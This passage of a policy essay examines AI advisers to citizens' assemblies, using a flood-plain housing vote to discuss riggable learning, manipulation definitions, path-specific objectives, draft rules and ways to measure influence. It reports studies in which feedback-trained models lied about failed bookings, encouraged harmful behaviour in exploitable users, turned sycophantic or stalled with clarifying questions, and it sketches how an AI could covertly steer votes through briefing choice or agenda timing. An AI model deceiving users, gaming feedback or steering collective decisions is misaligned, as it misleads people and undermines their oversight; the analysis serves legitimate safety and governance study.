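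If the city lets an AI in this position start preparing the ground for houses before the assembly meets, the AI has a reason to keep postponing an assembly that it expects to choose restoration. If it can do nothing and earn nothing until the assembly decides, it has a reason to ask for a decision even when it expects a score of only 1.

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the goals, so that it will want white to win when it plays black, and black to win when it plays white. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that its goal is a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then tries to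 lose every game.

Something similar could happen in a city with many assemblies. Suppose a draw decides whether an assembly will discuss site A or site B, and the AI has to fix its standard briefing before the draw. One briefing leads members to build on A, where people most need homes, and to restore B. A second briefing leads them to build on B, where building is easier, and to restore A, where restoring is easier. Under both briefings, half of all assemblies choose building. An auditor who looked only at that share would see no difference, though the second briefing gives the AI an easy job every time.

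### Obeying a vote that never took place

The paper uses the example of an envelope to explain its remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal, but one told to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the agent is instead told to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so no longer affects its goal.

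In general, the designers fix a default policy, a way the agent might have behaved, and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by behaving that way. For the flood plain, the default policy might be to convene the assembly, send out the clerk's briefing and do nothing else. The AI would then gain nothing by slanting its own briefing, because its goal would still be what members would have decided after reading the clerk's. The remedy worked on the grid. When the parents were known to disagree and the default was to ask the mother, the ordinary learner walked to her first, though her answer was already known, and earned 9.5, while the counterfactual learner went straight to the money and earned 9.9.

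That agent knew what the mother would say, but nobody knows what forty residents would have decided after a briefing they never read. Someone has to estimate it. If the AI makes the estimate, it acts on its own prediction rather than on the vote. Unless the city can check the prediction, an AI that gains from high scores also has a reason to predict "build". If officials make the estimate, the AI has a reason to influence them.

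The city could find out by holding a second assembly with the clerk's briefing and no AI, but then it could just obey that assembly and skip the first. A second assembly would also be a poor check on the AI, because forty people are a small sample. If 55% of residents would choose building after either briefing, two separately drawn assemblies would reach different decisions about 39% of the time (with ties settled by a coin toss), even if nobody steered either one.

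A deeper problem is that deliberation should be able to change people's minds. Suppose the AI corrects an outdated flood map in the clerk's briefing, and members then vote 30 to 10 against building. If they would have voted for houses had the map not been corrected, the counterfactual AI has to build houses. It has no incentive to steer the actual vote, but only because that vote doesn't affect what it does. This is not procedural deference, and the thirty members would be right to feel ignored.

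A better default policy could include the correct map, expert witnesses and three weekends of discussion. But whoever writes that policy gains much of the power over the agenda that the AI has lost, and has to write it before anyone knows which map will turn out to be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. A city that corrects a map or adds an option halfway through is making this kind of modification.

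The envelope from an hour ago is easier to arrange, because it corresponds to a vote that ends before the AI gets involved. But this protects only one decision. By the next vote, residents will have lived for a year with whatever the AI built and whatever it told them about it.

### Models that learn from their raters

The agents in this theory know the odds and choose by calculation, but language models mostly acquire their habits through training. Developers score a model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people give the scores, a model can raise its scores by doing better work or by influencing those people.

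Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how readily the second can happen. They trained small models on approval from simulated users. A booking assistant whose tool kept failing learned to tell users it had made the booking. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip. In another experiment, a chatbot for personal problems learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use among the 2% of users who would reward it for this, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between that chatbot and the original model.

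Larger models aren't reliably more or less likely to exploit users. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from that work, where half the users in each were exploitable. Larger models exploited those users less when they played a therapist, but more when they gave general advice or answered political questions. The researchers traced the reversal to features such as the model's assigned role and how openly the prompt signalled that a user was vulnerable. A city can therefore infer little from a model's size about how it would treat an assembly.

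Companies have seen milder versions of this with real users, who may be harder to exploit than simulated ones. Meta trained a chatbot partly to give replies that were predicted to earn a heart emoji. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts in a live test. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model had learned to end conversations because people tend to give hearts at the end of pleasant ones.

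In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together caused this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it.

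The closest parallel to an AI that chooses when to consult people is Composer, a coding model that the company Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Each question looked like caution, but the share of replies containing edits kept falling until the company noticed and changed the scoring. An AI that loses points for unpopular decisions might likewise keep recommending further consultation.

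Some developers have become wary of this kind of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in use, concludes that predictions of users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct training target. Its team uses them only as one of the scores for ranking candidate replies.

### How votes differ from ratings

Raters judge what the model has just written, but people voting on the flood plain judge the options, and the result sets the AI's next task. None of the experiments above had a model take its goal from the result of a vote.

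*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest. El and Zou had two small models write campaign statements for real candidates, asked 20 simulated voters to choose between pairs of statements, and trained the models on the winners. The best-performing trained model won 54.9% of the time against its untrained version. The share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, although it was instructed to stay truthful. In a sales version of the experiment, real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56% of the time, but El and Zou didn't test the campaign statements on real voters. The model also had the fixed task of winning, whereas the flood-plain AI would have to learn that one result suits it better before it had any reason to campaign.

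Secret ballots change what a model can learn. In an experiment in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), some simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. When the model couldn't identify these users, it became more likely to tell everyone that they weren't at fault. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users, it cleared people who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking the model to be honest did not measurably prevent this. When the model could see what each user wanted, it cleared those who wanted reassurance almost every time and was stricter with the others.

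By analogy, an AI that learns only from the totals of a secret ballot would probably give all forty members a briefing with the same slant, while one that learns from each member's ratings could tailor its answers to each member. A general slant is at least easier to catch, because every member receives it. The analogy is loose, though, since the model in the experiment still received a separate score for each conversation.

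Votes are also rare. Han and colleagues trained their predictor on a million examples, 100,000 of which had earned a heart. A city that holds an assembly every month gets 12 results a year, and it would be hard to tell which sentence in a briefing had influenced any of them. An AI could hardly learn to steer votes from so few results. But a developer might also train it on simulated assemblies, as El and Zou did with simulated voters. If the AI learned to steer those, it could do the same in its first real assembly.

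Many models may have no incentive to steer the vote. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to check. The method is to draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, leaving out any information that is of no use to the agent's decision. An agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the agent's score. For the flood-plain AI, the chain runs from the briefing to the vote, then to the goal, then to the score. If developers finish training the model before the city uses it, and nobody scores it on how the project turns out, the vote reaches the model only as an instruction and the link from goal to score is missing.

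Removing that link leaves the others in place. If members rate the briefing and developers train the AI on those ratings, the AI has a reason to please members, whatever they decide. A model can also lean towards one side without an incentive, as Gemma 3 did when it edited people's posts.

The incentive doesn't have to come from training on votes either. If the city instructs its AI to achieve as much as possible on whatever goal the assembly sets, a model that plans well could work out that "build" is the easier goal, even if it was never trained on votes. The experiments on ratings don't test this, because they measure habits that training has reinforced. If the city instead told the AI to do an adequate job of whatever the assembly decides, the AI would have less to gain from steering, as long as "adequate" is about as easy to reach for a wetland as for 600 homes.

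## What would a rule against manipulation have to say?

An AI can steer a vote even when it gains nothing from the result, so a city also needs a non-manipulation requirement, a rule that forbids its AI to steer votes in specified ways. It is hard to decide which ways to forbid, because a ban on all of them would also stop the AI from correcting a flood map.

We can test possible rules on the following case. The AI drafts twelve briefings about the flood plain. Every sentence in them is true, and a fair-minded editor would accept any of the twelve. The AI predicts a 45% chance that the assembly will choose houses after reading the plainest draft and a 60% chance after reading the most effective one. It sends the most effective draft and doesn't mention the others.

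### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss this account and several others in relation to AI in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023).

The AI in the example chose its briefing on purpose, and members don't know that it had eleven others to choose from. So on this account, whether the briefing is allowed depends on why it works. The account forbids the briefing if it wins votes by giving the flood risk as 1% a year instead of 26% over a mortgage, because that exploits people's trouble with compound probabilities. But it permits a briefing that wins votes by explaining insurance more clearly, even if the AI chose it for the same reason. The AI may be unable to determine which is true,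 because a model can predict votes without being able to explain them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a simpler definition, under which an AI manipulates people if it covertly steers them towards an objective it hides from them. If the AI is secretly aiming for houses, a rule based on this definition would forbid its choice of briefing, however the briefing works. The rule would allow the same briefing if the AI announced its aim.

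It is unclear how much an AI has to disclose before its influence stops being hidden. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. They add that it isn't obvious which of these matter. Members who read the label "An AI prepared this briefing" would learn nothing from it about the other drafts.

Some manipulation is done openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips. A briefing could open with a photograph of a homeless family and ask members how they would explain a "no" to the children. Everyone would see what the photograph was for, but it might still work. Carroll and colleagues would call influence coercion if people notice it but don't accept it. But they also describe coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable choice, and these members still have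 three.

### Faulty reasoning

On other accounts, manipulation is wrong because of what it does to people's reasoning. The philosopher Robert Noggle sorts theories of manipulation into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure.

A rule against bypassing reason would permit all twelve briefings, since members read facts and think about them. It would also permit much of the AI persuasion that researchers have measured, because a lot of the effect in those experiments came from facts. A stricter rule against trickery would also forbid paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

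Noggle himself holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator accepts. An AI manipulates members if it thinks they ought to consider the 26% figure but gives them the 1% figure because they will underestimate it. But an AI that sincerely believes the most effective briefing helps members see the issue correctly can pick that briefing every time without manipulating them by this definition, although procedural deference was meant to stop the AI from acting on its own view of the best outcome.

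Broader definitions include too much. Carroll and colleagues discuss one based on bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states. The people who proposed it admit that a moving story might count as manipulation under it. Graphic warnings about smoking also work on the emotions without adding information, but they don't seem clearly manipulative.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four factors that definitions of manipulation combine: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They find problems with each and don't settle on a definition.

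An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. Knowing about this incentive helps developers prevent manipulation, but it doesn't show whether any took place. A system may never act on its incentive, and an untrained system, which has no such incentive, could still manipulate someone by chance, though this is very unlikely.

An AI has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One test is to change which briefing wins the most votes. If the AI's choice changes too, it is choosing briefings for their effect. If it keeps sending the same one, it may just prefer short briefings. A rule based on intent forbids the choice in the example but permits accidental steering.

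Anyone judging whether the briefing did harm has to choose another way of preparing for the vote to compare it with, as does anyone claiming that the AI changed the result. Harm is also a poor test for a rule about votes, because members have met to decide whether the houses would do more harm than good.

A few researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would make software manipulative if it orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

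### Why "be neutral" doesn't settle it

If a city told its AI to be neutral, the briefing would depend on which of several meanings of neutrality the AI used. Suppose the briefing has 1,200 words to divide among the options. Of the 40 members, 16 initially favour building, 14 restoring and 10 leaving the land alone. Of 20 sound studies of the site, 4 support building, 12 restoring and 4 leaving it alone.

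| How the AI divides the words | Build | Restore | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| By members' initial support | 480 | 420 | 300 |
| By the evidence | 240 | 720 | 240 |

Equal space depends on how someone counts the options. If the AI splits "build" into houses and a business park, each of the four options gets 300 words, and building gets 600 in total. Dividing space by support favours what people already believe, when deliberation is supposed to let them reconsider it. Dividing it by evidence works for questions such as how often the river floods, but studies can't show how many homes a wetland is worth.

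The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, combined two of these standards. OpenAI (2025) told models to give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidence. Here, acceptance alone would give building 480 words and evidence alone would give it 240, and the instruction doesn't specify how to combine them. The same version also treats refusing to discuss a controversial topic as an agenda, because silence favours the status quo.

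If the AI can work out how each of these meanings of neutrality would affect the vote and then choose between them, it can steer the vote while remaining neutral by a reasonable definition. So the city has to choose the standard before anyone drafts the briefing.

### Removing the reward for changing minds

Developers can also try to build a rule into the AI's objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method stops rewarding an AI for effects that pass through anything delicate.

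For the flood plain, the method has four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of causes and effects, like the one used earlier to check for incentives. One path runs from the briefing to members' opinions, then to the vote and then to the AI's score. Another runs from the briefing to the staff time it uses up, and from there to the score.
2. Mark opinions as delicate and remove the arrows through which the AI affects them. This includes indirect routes. If a long briefing makes the meeting run late, and tired members vote differently, the arrow from the late meeting to their opinions has to go as well.
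3. Choose a default action, such as sending the clerk's briefing, and estimate what members would think after it.
4. Score every possible briefing as if members held those opinions, but count its other effects as usual.

The earlier example scored building at 10 and restoring at 1. If the clerk's briefing gives building a 45% chance, an ordinary AI expects a score of 5.05 from that briefing and 6.4 from one that raises the chance to 60%. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation uses 45% for both briefings, so both score 5.05 and the AI gains nothing by persuading anyone.

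An AI with this objective can still respond to what people actually decide. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, and the agent would have to push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them, while the path-specific agent takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Similarly, the city's AI would plan its briefing as if the briefing couldn't affect the vote, and then carry out whatever members chose. This is an advantage over giving the AI the goal it would have learned without its own briefing. That goal could require it to build houses that 30 of the 40 members had just voted against.

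But the AI can still influence the decision after the incentive to do so is removed. Suppose the more effective briefing is also shorter and saves staff time worth 0.1 points. It now scores 5.15, against 5.05 for the other briefing, so the AI sends it, and the real chance of houses rises to 60%. The AI had no reason to cause or avoid that change.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated article recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed their drift but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. So the method is safe only if the thing it is meant to protect is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do it much harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people think critically and many influences pull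 them in different directions, but that seems less true of forty people who have all read the same briefing.

The method can also remove good incentives. If members' beliefs about flooding count as delicate, the AI gets no reward for correcting an outdated map, so the city would have to reward accuracy another way. Someone has to choose the default briefing and decide which beliefs are delicate, a choice that Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

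### When the AI changes what people want

Judging an AI's influence by whether it gives people what they want doesn't work if the AI also changes what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose mental state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions, and those actions can change the person's state.

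In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and gives being shown one a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives being shown each further one a score of +100. The earlier and later Bobs disagree about what the AI should do, and the mathematics can't show which to trust. The researchers compare eight notions of alignment for such cases.

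One notion judges each action by what the person wants at the time. Showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, once he wants them. The total is 100, so the AI converts him. Procedural deference is similar, because the AI serves whatever majority exists at each vote. If developers scored the AI on how satisfied residents were with each year's decision, it could raise its total score by leaving them dissatisfied one year if that made them easier to please later.

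Another notion uses what the person wanted at the start as the standard for everything. That protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the AI keeps him believing and pulls him back if he loses interest. A city that used this notion would be stuck with its first vote. The notion also doesn't reliably prevent the AI from influencing people. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, so the AI turns him into one, and he then hates the life.

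The most cautious notion, ParetoUD, allows only plans that are at least as good as the AI doing nothing, according to every preference the person might come to have. Among those plans, it picks one that can't be improved according to one preference without becoming worse according to another. In Bob's case, the only allowed plan is to do nothing. On the flood plain, supporters of the wetland would reject any briefing that made houses more likely, and supporters of houses would reject any that made them less likely. The AI might not even be able to correct the map, since mental states include beliefs and a resident who was sure of the old map could object.

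Making the AI plan only one vote ahead doesn't solve the problem either. That rules out influence that takes years to produce results, but clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses a website its users' trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it. This gives a city a reason to write down particular things the AI may not do instead of waiting for the right formula.

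### What existing rules cover

AI developers and legislators have written rules on manipulation, but these mostly cover what an AI says to people, not how it organises a vote.

| | What the AI tells people | Options and their order | Date of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Covered | Only if the user sets limits | Only if the user sets limits |
| Anthropic's constitution | Covered | Only by interpretation | Only by interpretation |
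| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered in severe cases | Possible but unlikely | Possible but unlikely |

The October 2025 Model Spec forbids a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, and it recognises that selective emphasis and omitted viewpoints can be forms of steering. But developers may tell a model to argue for one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. If the city's housing department told the AI to favour houses, the agenda would be the department's, so this rule would not cover it.

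The same version bans content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allows persuasion aimed at a broad audience. So the AI couldn't write each member a briefing that played on that member's fears, but it could write one persuasive briefing for all forty if asked. The Spec also requires a model doing a long task to agree with its user on what it may do and when it must stop for approval. A city could use that agreement to keep the AI out of decisions about the options and the date, but the Spec doesn't call for this.

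In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. One could read that as covering a group's control of its own agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, they may offer little help with a difficult case like choosing among twelve truthful briefings.

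Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. That test handles the example well, because it would be awkward to tell members that their briefing was chosen as the one most likely to make them vote for houses. The constitution also asks Claude not to help anyone gain power illegitimately, and to consider whether the process is fair, accountable and open. But an AI could save its favourite option for the last round, or propose a vote in September, without breaking any law or deceiving anyone.

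Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The twelve briefings probably fall outside the ban, since they inform members accurately and people disagree about the harm. The ban isn't limited to conversation, and it protects groups as well as individuals, so a rigged agenda could in principle be covered. But members who vote their way round a majority cycle may understand every vote they cast, in which case the agenda may not impair their ability to make an informed decision.

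Accidental steering is also hard to fit under the word "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which predates the Act's final text, interprets the word as requiring intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can attribute intent to an AI based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects would make the rule more like negligence law, and would probably suit a city better.

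### A draft requirement

A requirement for the flood-plain AI could have five clauses.

1. *The AI does not choose the options, the order of votes, the default outcome or the date, and residents can force a vote on anything it has treated as routine.* The city can check this from its own records. If officials ask the AI for suggestions, though, the records won't show what it left out.

2. *The AI does not choose facts, drafts or tests for their effect on the result. It may choose them for accuracy, relevance and clarity.* This forbids the choice of briefing in the example but still lets the AI correct a map. An auditor can partly check it by changing which draft would win the most votes and seeing whether the AI's choice follows, provided the AI doesn't recognise the audit.

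3. *The city decides how to divide space among the options before the AI drafts anything, and it publishes a log of every document the AI consulted.* Anyone can count the words and read the log. Whether each option got its best arguments is a matter of judgement.

4. *Nobody trains or scores the AI on which option wins, how easy that option is to carry out, or how much members liked the briefing.* The city can't check this by watching the AI. OpenAI acknowledges that some commitments in its Model Spec also go beyond directly measurable behaviour. Test suites such as the one that Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe measure how well models follow the Spec, so for this clause an auditor would need the developer's training records.

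5. *If an error or slant in the preparation could have changed the result, the city tells members and lets them vote again, whether or not anyone intended it.* An auditor can often find the error. To show that it could have changed the result, someone has to estimate how the same members would have voted without it.

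## How can an AI's influence on a collective decision be measured?

An AI's influence on a vote is the difference between the decision people reached and the one they would have reached under a baseline, such as having no adviser or a human adviser. Nobody can observe that second decision, so a city measuring the influence has to choose a baseline and estimate what people would have decided under it.

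Suppose 48% of residents would support building on the flood plain if they had no adviser, 52% if the city's clerk briefed them and 55% if the AI did. The AI's effect is 7 percentage points compared with no adviser and 3 compared with the clerk. The baseline also determines whether the AI changed the result, because the plan would have failed with no adviser but passed with the clerk's briefing.

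Published results depend on the baseline in the same way. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. On a five-point scale, it raised support for such policies by 0.36 points compared with an unrelated video. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case raised support by 0.35. The chatbot's effect was therefore clear against the unrelated video but undetectable against the teacher. The result can also depend on which human is the baseline, since Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI out-argued elite debaters.

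Surveying people before and after an AI advises them isn't enough to measure its influence, because their opinions can change for other reasons. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants discussing facial recognition moved about a third of a point towards opposing it on a seven-point scale, whether they had prepared with a chatbot or watched an irrelevant video. Surveying only the chatbot users would therefore have overstated the chatbot's influence.

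A city deciding whether to replace its clerk with an AI should compare the two, but that comparison misses any influence they share. If both rely on the same outdated flood map, the AI's measured effect could be zero even though the map determines the outcome of the vote.

### Randomising whole groups

An experiment has to randomly assign whole groups to either the AI or the baseline and compare the groups' results. If only half the people in a room received the AI's briefing, those it persuaded might persuade people in the other half, who therefore couldn't be treated as unaffected.

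NIH's *Individually Randomized Group-Treatment Trials*, guidance from the US medical research agency, warns that researchers who ignore participants' influence on one another will get too many false positives. If the public is evenly divided, random selection alone makes support in assemblies of 40 vary with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Suppose discussion makes members of the same assembly more alike in their views, raising the standard deviation to 15 points. If the AI had no effect, a test that treated members as independent would then give a false positive about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

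The number of groups needed depends on the spread between them and on the size of the shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift at the 5% significance level, each arm of the experiment needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² = 392 groups.

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Two arms of 392 assemblies, with 40 members per assembly, would take 31,360 people. Detecting the 7-point effect compared with no adviser would take only 72 assemblies per arm, so the baseline that matters more to a city with a competent clerk requires over five times as many assemblies to test against.

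Surveying members before they meet can reduce the number of groups an experiment needs. If their initial opinions explain half the variation between groups' results, it needs 196 groups per arm. Using smaller groups reduces the total number of participants, but three strangers typing for a few minutes may not respond to an adviser the way an assembly would over three weekends.

These numbers should also lower confidence in findings of no effect. Li and colleagues had about 130 groups per arm and planned to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations in the quality of discussion. If the standard deviation across groups is 15 points, a 3-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations, and an experiment of that size would miss it about 64% of the time. Their results are therefore good evidence that the chatbot didn't have a large influence, but weak evidence against a small one.

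The comparison also needs more than one human adviser. If one clerk briefs every group in the baseline arm, the experiment can't separate the effect of having a human adviser from that of the clerk's charm. According to NIH, no valid analysis is possible when a single person delivers all of a treatment. A city that plans to buy one particular AI can test just that AI, but should compare it with several clerks.

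Researchers need to record what groups decide as well as how much they agree. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, AI facilitators moved money between causes without significantly changing agreement. For the flood plain, the record should include each member's vote before and after, the winning option and any conditions attached to it. The conditions matter because "restore the wetland" and "restore the wetland unless rents rise" might get equally high agreement.

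### When there is only one assembly

A country that holds one national assembly with an AI adviser has a sample of one group, however many members the assembly has. Holding a second assembly with a human adviser for comparison wouldn't help much. If assembly results have a standard deviation of 15 points, two assemblies with identical advisers would differ by 10 points or more about 64% of the time.

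Running several panels in parallel is better than running two, but the experiment can still detect only large effects. With ten panels in each arm, the AI would have to shift support by about 20 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, ran three standardised citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland at around the same time, one near an existing wind farm, one near a planned one and one near neither. The make-up of each jury affected how far opinions moved and in which direction, so a difference between two panels may not be caused by their advisers.

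A single assembly could also survey its members at several stages, as Thompson and colleagues did with the juries. They surveyed jurors at the start, after the evidence, after a period of reflection and after deliberation. In all three places, opinions moved most during the information phase. If an AI wrote the briefing and opinions moved only after members began talking to one another, the briefing is a less likely cause, though members may have needed time to use what they read.

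An assembly that discusses two subjects can test the effect of discussing each one by varying their order. For *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants in a Connecticut deliberative poll discuss airport expansion first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The other half took the subjects in reverse order, so at the midpoint each half had discussed a subject that the other had not. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports a larger effect on revenue sharing, probably because people had already heard a lot about the airport.

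A city could adapt this by giving half of an assembly's small groups the AI's briefing on housing and the clerk's on transport, and giving the other half the clerk's briefing on housing and the AI's on transport. Members would have to answer the survey before the full assembly met, and some would still discuss the briefings with members of other groups at lunch.

Researchers could also replay the decision. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened online juries under new pseudonyms, so that members didn't realise they had deliberated together before. But members could still remember the arguments. For the flood plain, recruiting new groups would avoid that problem. Each group would receive either the original briefing or a version with one change, such as restoring a survey that the AI left out. This wouldn't recreate the assembly,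 but it would show whether the omission could sway people.

### From a shift in support to a different result

A 2-point shift in support hardly matters when 70% of people are on one side, but it can affect the outcome of a close vote. Suppose forecasts of support are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. A plan with 50% expected support has an even chance of winning. If the AI adds 2 points, the plan loses only if the forecast was more than 2 points (half a standard deviation) too high, so its chance of winning rises to about 69%.

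| Expected support without the AI | Chance of winning | Chance with 2 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 45% | 11% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 55% | 89% | 96% |

The effect depends on how predictable the vote is. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022), a report by the American association of pollsters, found that late national polls in 2020 missed the margin between the candidates by 4.5 points on average, the worst error in 40 years. That is only a little over 2 points on each candidate's share, so an error of 4 points on the share is large for a presidential election, though it seems more plausible for a referendum that few people have heard of. With an error of 2 points, the same shift would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 84%.

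A poll's published margin of error is too small to use here because it usually covers only random sampling error. *Survey Statistics* (2026) describes research that found the total error to be about twice as large.

A 2-point shift in support matters less in an assembly, where the result already depends heavily on who is drawn and what they say to each other. If support varies by 15 points across assemblies of 40 people, 2 extra points raise an evenly matched plan's chance of winning from 50% to only about 55%.

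To convert an experimental result into votes, researchers must also estimate how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of their video's experimental effect would remain if it ran as an online advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

In the experiment, the video and the chatbot each raised support for the college-fees policy by about 13 percentage points. Estimates differ on how much of such an effect would persist outside an experiment. If either one reached every voter in an even contest with a forecast error of 4 points, the chance of winning would rise from 50% to 68% on the median estimate, 51% on the lowest and 97% on the highest. Doubling the number of participants in the experiment would not narrow that range. An official adviser's effect might shrink less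 than an advertisement's.

A city that makes many decisions can look for steering across all of them. Before each vote, an auditor could write down which option the AI seems likely to favour, perhaps because it is easier to carry out, and then count how often that option wins. If the AI's side wins 69% of votes that would otherwise be evenly matched, the auditor needs about 52 such votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the influence. Comparing each option's share of the vote with a forecast would take only about 32, because this also takes the margin of each result into account. The forecast has to be based on the period before the AI started advising anyone, or it will already include the AI's influence and the comparison will hide it.

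An assembly that meets monthly would need more than two and a half years to hold even 32 votes. The city could strengthen the evidence by tossing a coin before each decision to choose between the AI and the clerk, but it would then need more decisions.

### DeliberationBench

These methods estimate how much an AI influences people, but not whether that influence is good. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI's influence against deliberative polls. They argue that if talking to an AI changes opinions in the same direction as a well-run deliberation does, that is some reason to think its influence is acceptable.

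The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 policy proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. Three-quarters of participants discussed their policy topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade, and the policy conversations averaged about ten minutes.

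Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the others.

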